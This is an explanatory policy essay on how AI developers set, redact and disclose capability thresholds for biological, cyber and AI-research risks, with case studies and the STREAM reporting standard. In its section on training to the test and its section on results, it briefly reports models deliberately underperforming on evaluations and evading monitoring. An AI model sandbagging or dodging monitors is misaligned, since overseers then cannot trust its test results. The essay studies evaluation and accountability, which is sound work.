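# Secret and redacted capability thresholds for AI, and how the public can hold them to account

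## Capability thresholds and the reasons for keeping them secret

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which extra safeguards, review or restraint are due. The companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. Governments have begun to demand these documents, and the United States has started to set its own threshold. Thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

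Under a capability threshold, a developer promises to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that this if-then form suits dangers that have not arrived yet, because developers then build safeguards neither too early nor too late. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with other kinds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm, as in aviation regulation, but nobody has the failure data to do that reliably for AI. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds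 as a compromise, which they apply by testing what a model can do.

Some of the details that define a capability threshold would help an attacker, so companies redact parts of their safety documents and governments classify parts of theirs. Everyone else has to trust that the thresholds are sensible and that someone is keeping to them.

### One threshold at work

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a threshold for cyberattacks that it calls Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

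On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain a hostile web page, and ran commands on the computer underneath. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold.

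In response to the verdict, OpenAI trained Astra to resist people who try to trick it past its restrictions. In a set of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company also added monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task, and it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It released Astra two days later, with a *Safety overview* (2026) of the launch. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed another precaution that summer, a two-week pause in some of its training, to both the finding about Astra and a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

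A cut-off is the result on a particular test that counts as reaching a capability threshold, or as safely below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes performance levels that the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. The description gives no figures, and OpenAI leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an older model, came closer to showing how a number is used. Google reported that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This was enough to reach what Google calls an alert threshold, an early warning set below the capability threshold. Google judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but kept its safeguards in place anyway.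 It defines the capability threshold as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To judge a test result against that phrase, evaluators also need a cut-off, which is much easier to leave out of a public document.

### Who draws the line

At the end of 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve company policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, and most of the others do not. Thresholds differ just as widely within a single field. The Frontier Model Forum compares cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Amazon's covers a model that would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate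 their use, while Meta's describes an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy in July 2026 whose table of thresholds has four rows, none of them for cyberattacks.

Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model or a piece of information increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. Companies use different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, Google measures against a world without generative AI, and Microsoft measures against whatever people can get now, including models that anyone can download. The same model could show large uplift against OpenAI's baseline and hardly any against Microsoft's. Companies then ask whether the uplift is "significant" or "material",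 and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these words are so vague that each developer has to use its own judgment.

Lawmakers have so far mostly told developers to have thresholds without saying where to set them. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The US government's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead provides for a cyber threshold set through a classified process.

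### Six reasons for secrecy

The usual argument for hiding part of a threshold is that publishing it would create an information hazard, which is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A company or government can respond by redacting the document, which means removing that part before publication. A government can also classify the material, which legally restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it.

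Both tools also have uses beyond information hazards. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, which describe the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among the grounds for redacting these reports. Six reasons matter for thresholds in particular.

Publishing the details of a capability test can help attackers. In one test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in a chain of attacks. OpenAI began notifying the software's maintainers, but until they issue a fix, a full record of the test would show attackers how to break into any computer that runs the software.

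**Drawing attention to a danger.** Disclosure can cause harm by showing people where to look, even when every fact was already available. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to new chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers. A malicious reader who saw such a list would learn which routes experts fear, even if each had already appeared in a journal.

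Secrecy can keep attackers from learning how to stay just under a detection limit. For example, OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk, and someone who knew exactly which behaviour led to that assessment could avoid it. This is a good reason to hide the rules for monitoring users, but a poor reason to hide a model's capability threshold, since an attacker gains very little from learning whether the threshold is nine challenges or eleven.

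**Training to the test.** Keeping test questions secret makes scores harder to distort. If test material gets into the training data, a model may score well from memory and look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI was worried about this kind of contamination, so it did not rely on Astra's perfect score. It built a private test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. A developer who wanted to avoid safeguards would want a lower score, and could train the model to fail the test questions while leaving the underlying ability alone. A model might even fail them on purpose without retraining. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

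**Protecting commercial secrets.** A risk assessment may draw on a model's size and how the company trained it. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to keep details such as a model's architecture, cost or size confidential. These details would be useful to a competitor whether or not disclosing them could hurt anyone.

**Protecting state intelligence.** OpenAI notes in its governance framework that nobody can fully study the risk of nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is itself classified. Cyber tests may raise a similar problem. If an intelligence agency wrote a test around flaws that only it knew about, publishing the test would reveal them. The executive order does not explain why its process is classified, so this is only a plausible motive.

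Each of these reasons justifies hiding a different thing, and for a different length of time. The periods below are rough.

| Reason | What it justifies hiding | Until roughly when |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift to attackers | Working exploits, laboratory methods, correct test answers | A fix is in place; for some biological methods, perhaps never |
| Drawing attention | The list of feared routes, or the stress on one of them | The danger is common knowledge or defences exist |
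| Staying under a detection limit | The triggers for monitoring users | The developer changes the triggers |
| Training to the test | Questions and answers, and perhaps the cut-off | The developer retires the test |
| Commercial secrets | Architecture, size, cost, training methods | Rivals no longer gain from knowing |
| State intelligence | What an agency knows and how it found out | The source or method is out of use |

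If a developer puts all its reasons for secrecy under one label, everything stays hidden for as long as the longest-lasting reason applies. A page might contain a browser exploit, the cut-off for the test that produced it, and a remark about training methods. The exploit may need hiding for a few weeks. The cut-off needs hiding only while the test is in use, and developers do retire tests. Google has retired several older cyber evaluations because they added little to its newer ones. The remark about training might stay sensitive for years, but for reasons other than public safety. If all three are redacted as "sensitive", a reader can't tell which parts should be released, or when. A company with a weak commercial reason for a redaction also has an incentive to cite the stronger safety reason that applies to nearby text. Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in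 its public risk reports and aims to give a short justification, but warns that in many cases this will be very general.

### Three questions an outsider cannot answer

Even a well-founded secret has a cost. When a criterion is hidden, people outside the developer or agency cannot answer three questions about it.

Outsiders need to see a threshold's wording to judge whether it is sensible. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company published the new text with its changes marked, so anyone who thinks the new threshold is too lax can point to the wording and say why. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, complained soon after the executive order came out that its text does not make clear which factors will decide the threshold, or how much of them the public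 will see.

Google's record on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company has applied its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in that field, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not. Between the two, Google revised its framework, which it says is now better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, but readers can't tell whether Google improved the measurement or loosened the threshold without seeing both the old cut-off and the new one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the capability threshold. There are honest reasons to do this, but readers who can't see the numbers can't distinguish an honest update from a dishonest one.

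Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Two companies might submit equally capable models and get different answers, and only officials could notice. The government may share its assessments with developers where it thinks this appropriate, which could help a company check how officials treated its own model. But the company would also need to see its rivals' results to know whether the treatment was equal.

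## Which parts of a threshold can be published safely

A capability threshold has up to eight parts: the domain, the level of harm, the description of the ability, the threat model (who attacks, and by what general route), the test items, the cut-off, the result, and the safeguard that follows. Attackers could learn a lot from some parts and nothing from others, so a developer can publish most of a threshold and withhold the dangerous parts.

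A harmless, invented threshold can illustrate what can be published safely in each layer. In this example, a biscuit company fears that AI models will help amateurs copy its secret recipe, which stands in for a dangerous method.

| Layer | What the company publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Recipe copying | Nothing |
| Level of harm | The loss of a tenth of yearly sales | Nothing |
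| Ability | An untrained home baker can use the model to make a biscuit that tasters mistake for the real one | Nothing |
| Threat model | A hobbyist with an ordinary kitchen buys a packet, guesses the ingredients and bakes trial batches | The step that defeats most imitators |
| Test items | The number and type of questions (50, short answer), and two samples with any recipe details blacked out | 12 questions that contain parts of the recipe, for good; the others, until the company retires the test |
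| Cut-off | More than 30 correct answers, because untrained bakers with a search engine average 30 | Nothing |
| Result | 34 correct, with the model's safeguards off | Which of the 12 recipe questions it got right |
| Safeguard | The model refuses to help copy the biscuit | The phrases that trigger a refusal |

A reader who sees only the middle column can tell that the score of 34 is above the threshold of 30, so the company has to apply its safeguard. She can also object that 50 questions are too few, or that a written test is a poor measure of baking skill. If the company had kept the threshold secret, it could have claimed that 34 was safely below it, and nobody outside could have contradicted the claim.

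### Domain, harm and ability

Attackers gain almost nothing from reading that a company tests its models for help with biological weapons. Naming a danger that hardly anyone has thought of would be an exception. Outsiders can use a published list of domains to spot gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers loss of control over AI systems and counts large-scale scams among its catastrophic cyber outcomes. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, yet the table of thresholds in Anthropic's July policy has no row for them. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so it may well have a cyber threshold elsewhere, and readers who notice the gap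 can ask whether it does.

The level of harm is just as safe to publish. Knowing whether a company has drawn its line at a thousand deaths or ten thousand would not help anyone plan an attack. A clear figure would let outsiders compare companies and judge whether a precaution is proportionate. Anthropic gives a comparison instead of a figure. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, covering attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", but it gives no figure for the boundary between significant and severe harm. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but complained that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to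 outsiders.

A likely reason for the missing figure is that nobody at the company trusts the numbers enough to print them. Security can't explain the omission. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google called its estimates of CBRN harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Meta avoids numbers too, but it publishes the conditions a harm must meet to get on its list. The harm must be plausible, catastrophic and impossible today without general-purpose AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Readers can therefore work out why the list omits harms that build up slowly.

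Describing the ability takes a little more care, because an attacker could use a list of the exact skills that separate a specialist from an amateur to decide what to study or whom to hire. Companies can avoid this by describing the person the model would replace. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. Meta uses time to describe one cyber ability, which is finding and exploiting flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

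Publishing a threshold's wording also lets people see how it changes. When the Frontier Model Forum compared cyber thresholds in February, Meta's involved the takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Meta's second version describes a target whose security is "typical for that class of environment" and requires the attack to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The weaker target makes the threshold easier to reach, but the damage condition may make it harder. It isn't obvious whether the new version is stricter overall, but anyone can read both and argue about it.

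### The attacker and the route

A company can safely publish which attackers it is worried about. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Outsiders need these details to check whether a test matches the attacker the company describes. For example, a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do with the same model.

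The route, meaning the steps an attacker would take to cause harm, is the first layer that could be dangerous to publish. An attacker gains nothing from reading that they would have to obtain a weapon, produce it in quantity and deliver it, but a full sequence of tasks, with notes on which ones usually go wrong, comes close to being a plan. Meta publishes a short description of each threat scenario and a few of the abilities that would make it possible. It withholds the individual steps and the complete list of abilities while it works out "how to balance transparency and security". Readers can therefore see which scenarios Meta has considered, but not whether it tests every step at which a model might help.

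Google reached a different compromise for cyberattacks by publishing its method and withholding its findings. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

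Google did not publish the estimates, which makes sense because they would show criminals where AI could save them the most money. Enough is still public to support a useful criticism, which is that one or two experts per attack is very few and readers can't see how much they disagreed.

### Test questions, dangerous and harmless

Test items are the most hazardous part of a threshold to publish. The correct answer to a question about rescuing a failed laboratory procedure is laboratory advice, and the solution to a test that asks a model to break into a program is a working attack. Outsiders want to see the items because they determine what a score means, since easy questions and hard ones can produce the same percentage.

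Developers can publish the name, subject and size of a test. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what companies disclose, lists the tests behind an OpenAI system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. One test, TroubleshootingBench, deals with mistakes that people make in real laboratories. Others cover virology and molecular biology.

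A test's name can mislead, however, if a developer has changed the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. That probably improved it, but readers need to know about the change because OpenAI's scores are no longer comparable with scores on the original version.

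Developers also hide questions that could not help an attacker, to avoid contamination. They train models on text from the web, so if a company posts 200 harmless questions with answers, the next model may learn them. Deleting the page won't help much once other sites have copied it, and a filter that removes exact copies from the training data will miss paraphrases and translations.

Contamination may produce a falsely high score that triggers safeguards the model doesn't need. Worse, evaluators who know that the answers have leaked may dismiss a high score that is real. Contamination can happen during testing as well as training. In Google's cyber tests, the model can search the web while it works, so it could find a published solution.

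A developer that writes its own test questions knows them even if the public does not. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tried out several variants of a model on tests of general ability and tuned them too closely to a particular benchmark, and they warn that the same could happen with safety tests. A company can be held to account for this only if someone else holds some of the questions.

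Harmless test questions need to stay secret only while the test is in use. Google's 12 hard cyber challenges are a good candidate for release. Once Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of them, Google could learn very little about later models from them, and it had already commissioned a harder set. If Google published the old challenges, outsiders could check whether they deserved the label "hard".

### Why cyber secrets expire sooner

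Dangerous test items usually stay dangerous for longer in biology than in cyber. A software flaw loses most of its danger once the maker fixes it and users install the fix. Some machines never get the update, so some danger remains, but a developer can usually publish the item after a delay. A biological method can't be patched, so one that works today will probably still work in twenty years unless someone develops a vaccine, a treatment or some other defence.

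Google draws a similar contrast in explaining how well developers should protect their models against theft. It argues that a stolen model with dangerous CBRN abilities could be highly damaging because defences against some of those threats are hard to build. For cyber, it expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to reduce some of the harm, and concludes that the strictest security is probably not worth the loss of innovation. It still recommends the same level of security for both, which suggests the contrast has limits.

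A software patch closes one flaw but leaves the general technique for finding flaws intact, so a developer might publish last year's attack, now harmless, and still have good reason to hide the tools and instructions that helped its model find it. For biology, the developer needs something that can permanently stand in for the test item, since the item itself may never be safe to publish.

### The STREAM standard

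McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) for this situation. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups. The first version covers question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
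| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would show the ability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who created the marking scheme, and how people or models did the marking |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get its best performance |
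| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison would make no sense |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusions, what would prove them wrong, near-term forecasts, the time allowed for review, and notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Five people scored two real reports using a late draft of the standard to check that the criteria were clear, and McCaslin and colleagues reworded the standard in response. The score measures only how well a developer has described its tests, so a thorough report can earn full marks even if the tests are bad or the model is very dangerous.

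McCaslin and colleagues did not want the standard to lead anyone to publish hazardous information, so they asked biosecurity experts and others to flag risky criteria, and then changed or removed them. Their examples of hazardous material are detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and on little-known aspects of particular pathogens. A developer can say that its test covers virology without giving that level of detail.

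A developer that has to withhold something can still get full marks by giving the missing detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and saying so in its report. The report also includes a statement from that body about the material.

STREAM allows heavy redaction of sample questions, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The model answer by McCaslin and colleagues leaves out the name of the pathogen, the modification, and four steps of laboratory procedure. Notes state that the missing steps run to about 600 words and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can therefore see that the test demands long, multi-step answers and that the sample is close to average in difficulty. They have to take the percentile on trust, though the independent statement is supposed to help with that.

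### The cut-off

STREAM gives full credit only if a developer publishes the score ranges that would suggest an ability is present or absent, justifies them briefly, and states whether it chose them before or after running the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set the cut-off at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score that much. The test is multiple-choice and much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while one that scores higher might have it and needs further testing. The developer in the example had registered the cut-off with an outside party beforehand, so it could not change the cut-off after seeing the score.

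An attacker learns nothing about weapons from the number 60. The biosecurity experts did not remove the criterion in their review, which is some evidence that they saw little danger in it. Outsiders need the number to check whether the developer's conclusion follows from the result, so it may be the most useful number in the document for them. A safer summary would probably be less useful. A word such as "high" or "sufficient" would leave the developer to decide whether the result meets the criterion, though a range such as "between 55% and 65%" would keep most of the value.

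Anthropic has published numerical criteria for its threshold on automated AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It will measure the doubling against the rate it would otherwise expect, and against the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

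Anthropic works through the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the gain would have to be 9 × 9 = 81. A reader who took "double" to mean 18 would expect the threshold to be crossed at far too small a gain.

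Critics can use these numbers to argue that the threshold comes too late, or that a factor of five is arbitrary. But they can't apply the threshold themselves without Anthropic's measurements of its past progress, which could reveal commercial secrets about its computing power and methods.

Anthropic gives no such numbers for biological weapons. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so the obstacle here is uncertainty rather than secrecy. For its Claude 4 models, it did run a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan for and acquire biological weapons. The cut-off in such a trial could be a simple ratio, such as "people with the model score at least twice as high as people without it". McCaslin and colleagues think these trials can be very informative, but warn that their value may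 be limited if outsiders can't examine the methods.

When a developer publishes a model's score without the cut-off, readers can't tell where the threshold is. Google did not say how many of the 12 hard cyber challenges a model must solve to reach its alert threshold, only that Gemini 3 Pro's 11 were enough. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, and Google says that Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached a cyber alert threshold, under the previous version of its framework. Six may have been enough all along, Google may have raised the number later, or the earlier alert may have depended on other tests that Google has since retired. There may not be a single number, because Google allows alert thresholds to draw on expert opinion as well as scores.

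The capability threshold above it is no clearer. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the newer challenges, but the public doesn't know how many it would have had to solve to reach that threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which quotes Google's card for the next version, records that the model had stronger cyber abilities and was again past the alert threshold but below the capability threshold. Without a number, nobody outside Google can tell how close it was to the capability threshold.

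The best argument for hiding a cut-off is that developers might aim just below it, as chipmakers can design products to fit under a published export limit. This argument applies when a government sets the cut-off and keeps it secret from developers, because that makes the test harder for them to game. A developer that sets its own cut-off already knows where to aim, so hiding the number from everyone else only makes it harder to catch the developer gaming the test.

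### Results

An attacker can use a published result to decide which model is worth stealing or tricking. The overall score adds little to what someone could learn by trying the models, at least after they are released. A breakdown by topic is riskier because it may show which stage of an attack the model helps with most. Developers can usually publish the overall score without the breakdown.

Outsiders need to know both the score and how the developer got it. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 out of 12. Allowing retries is reasonable, since a real attacker can also try again, but the score means something different from 11 out of 12 on the first attempt. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google counted both anyway because its experts judged that the model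 could probably have solved them properly. A sceptical reader who knows this can exclude them and recalculate the score as nine.

Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on during testing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers report only the scores of models with safeguards in place. These models refuse many questions, so they look harmless until someone finds a way past the refusals. A model may also fail on purpose. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

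When the details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can publish a coarse rating instead. Outside testers rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate" on a four-step scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google published the rating without the questions behind it. Readers could compare the rating across models and see if it went up.

A developer can also publish its verdict before its scores. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, but it named no tests and gave no scores. The scores followed 25 days later. Publishing the verdict first let OpenAI warn people while it was still testing.

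Publishing only a verdict is less satisfactory when the evidence is never released. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its CBRN capability threshold. After more analysis, it "confirmed" that the model had not. The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions this in a single sentence and does not describe the analysis. The analysis may have been excellent, but a developer that changes its conclusion in its own favor should show more of its reasoning. Under STREAM, it would have to connect its conclusion to the evidence.

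### Safeguards

A developer can safely publish what kind of safeguard it uses, but often not the exact settings, because attackers could use them to avoid detection. Outsiders mainly want to check that the developer did what it promised, so the promise needs to be specific enough for them to tell whether it was kept.

Anthropic promises that its filters against known chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. Outsiders could in principle test this by attacking both sets of filters. Google names a security level for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and gives examples of the measures involved, such as background checks and a team that looks for insider threats. It reserves the right to change the specific measures, which it has to do if attackers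 change their methods.

Publishing the wording of a promise also lets outsiders see its weak points. At its highest risk level, Meta promises to tighten access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A critic can fairly ask how much protection the commercial condition leaves when a product is about to launch.

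### What the four companies publish

The comparison below covers the companies' frameworks, the Gemini 3 Pro report and OpenAI's announcements about Astra.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, loss of control |
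| Level of harm | For new weapons, at least as bad as COVID-19 | "Severe harm" | "Significant" or "severe", without figures | For cyber, large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, without figures |
| Ability | For new weapons, the model replaces scarce specialists | For cyber, it attacks many hardened systems without human help | For cyber, "sufficient uplift" for severe harm | For cyber, it finds flaws that would take experts a month or more |
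| Threat model | Attackers' training and budget, and the general route | For cyber, the type of target | For CBRN, attackers' resources; for cyber, the method of analysis without the estimates | Attackers' skill, and scenarios without the steps |
| Test items | Not fixed in advance | For Astra, names and descriptions of some tests | For cyber, the number of challenges and the skills they test | Not fixed in advance; promises details of public tests |
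| Cut-off | Numbers for automated research, none for weapons | Set in advance, without figures | Alert thresholds, without figures | Risk levels in words |
| Result | Promised in risk reports | For Astra, a verdict first and scores later | For Gemini 3 Pro, scores and expert judgments | Promised in a report for each major release |
| Safeguard | Types, with a minimum strength for filters | Types | Security level, with examples | Required before release; details depend on the model |

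The companies are fairly open about the attacker, which has little downside for them, and withhold the steps of an attack, which is sensible. But they publish the least about the cut-off, apart from Anthropic's criteria for automated research, even though it is one of the safest layers to publish. Danger to the public does not explain this well. Anthropic and Meta both say that their tests will change as models improve, and a company that picks new tests for each model can't publish the cut-offs in a policy a year ahead. It could, however, choose each cut-off before it runs the test and publish it alongside the score.

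## Attention hazards: the risk in naming a dangerous capability

Publishing the domain of a threshold may be harmful even though everyone already knows that biological weapons and cyberattacks exist. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorts harmful truths by how they help an attacker, and sometimes emphasis alone helps.

An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, so it requires no new information. Data hazards come from specific details, and idea hazards from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs to work out the rest. Even demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

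| Hazard | What someone reveals | Bostrom's example | A likely equivalent in an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon | The correct answer to a hazardous laboratory question |
| Idea | A general idea, or proof that it works | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb | News that a model has carried out a new kind of attack |
| Attention | The importance of something already public | A defence debate that dwells on viral attacks | A ranked list of the routes a company fears most |

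Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find one that is likely to work. Experts who discuss their society's worst weaknesses in public do part of that search for him. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at finding those weaknesses, the more useful their findings are to an enemy.

He set out to catalogue these hazards, so he does not estimate how common attention hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of open discussion. People usually turn to one document for those estimates.

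### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. On 31 December, *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years*, by Cullison and Higgins, described hundreds of files from one of them. One file was a memo to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999.

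Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. The next month, he and Atif started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* (2009), René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that "the enemy" in al-Zawahiri's memo may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and warned that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, thought the memo meant reporters like him. He told WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that journalists took care not to broadcast a recipe.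 His own programme had nevertheless shown experts explaining how simple a smallpox attack would be. That report first aired in October 2000, too late to have influenced the memo, but it shows that journalists who avoided data hazards by withholding recipes could still create the kind of attention hazard al-Zawahiri described.

The memo is good evidence that a real attacker took public warnings seriously. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had less reason to exaggerate than in a public statement.

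It is much weaker evidence that the warnings caused the programme. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna also report that when al-Qaeda formalised its structure in the early 1990s, it included a committee for such weapons. The warnings may have turned an existing ambition towards biological weapons, or only sped it up.

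The programme also failed. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The second had to abandon his laboratory after the US-led invasion in 2001. A US commission later concluded that the work had got further than intelligence agencies first estimated, but al-Qaeda never used it in an attack. The claim that the weapons were simple to make had caught al-Zawahiri's interest, but it was wrong for al-Qaeda. If anything, the exaggeration drew the group into a project it could not finish. I would not count on another failure, since a more capable group could respond to the same warning and succeed.

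For AI, this suggests that naming biological weapons is less risky than advertising that they have become easy to make. A company comes close to advertising this when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold for helping people who have basic training to make them.

Some later accounts overstate what the memo shows. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, write that al-Zawahiri started the programme in 2001 and replicated methods from scientific journals. But in the 1999 memo, as Pita and Gunaratna quote it, he was still asking Atif to find someone who could obtain the articles. The later version makes the case an example of the risk from publishing data rather than the risk from drawing attention to a capability, which would support much wider restrictions on science.

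*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts an older case. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful, and it then developed and used them in the Second World War. Few people would conclude that the ban should have been kept quiet, so a real attention hazard can still be worth accepting.

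### Would a list of feared AI abilities guide attackers?

Suppose a company studies a hundred ways its model might help someone cause mass harm and finds that four are realistic. If it publishes the four, an attacker can skip the other ninety-six. This is the best argument for secrecy, and its strength depends mostly on how specific the published list is.

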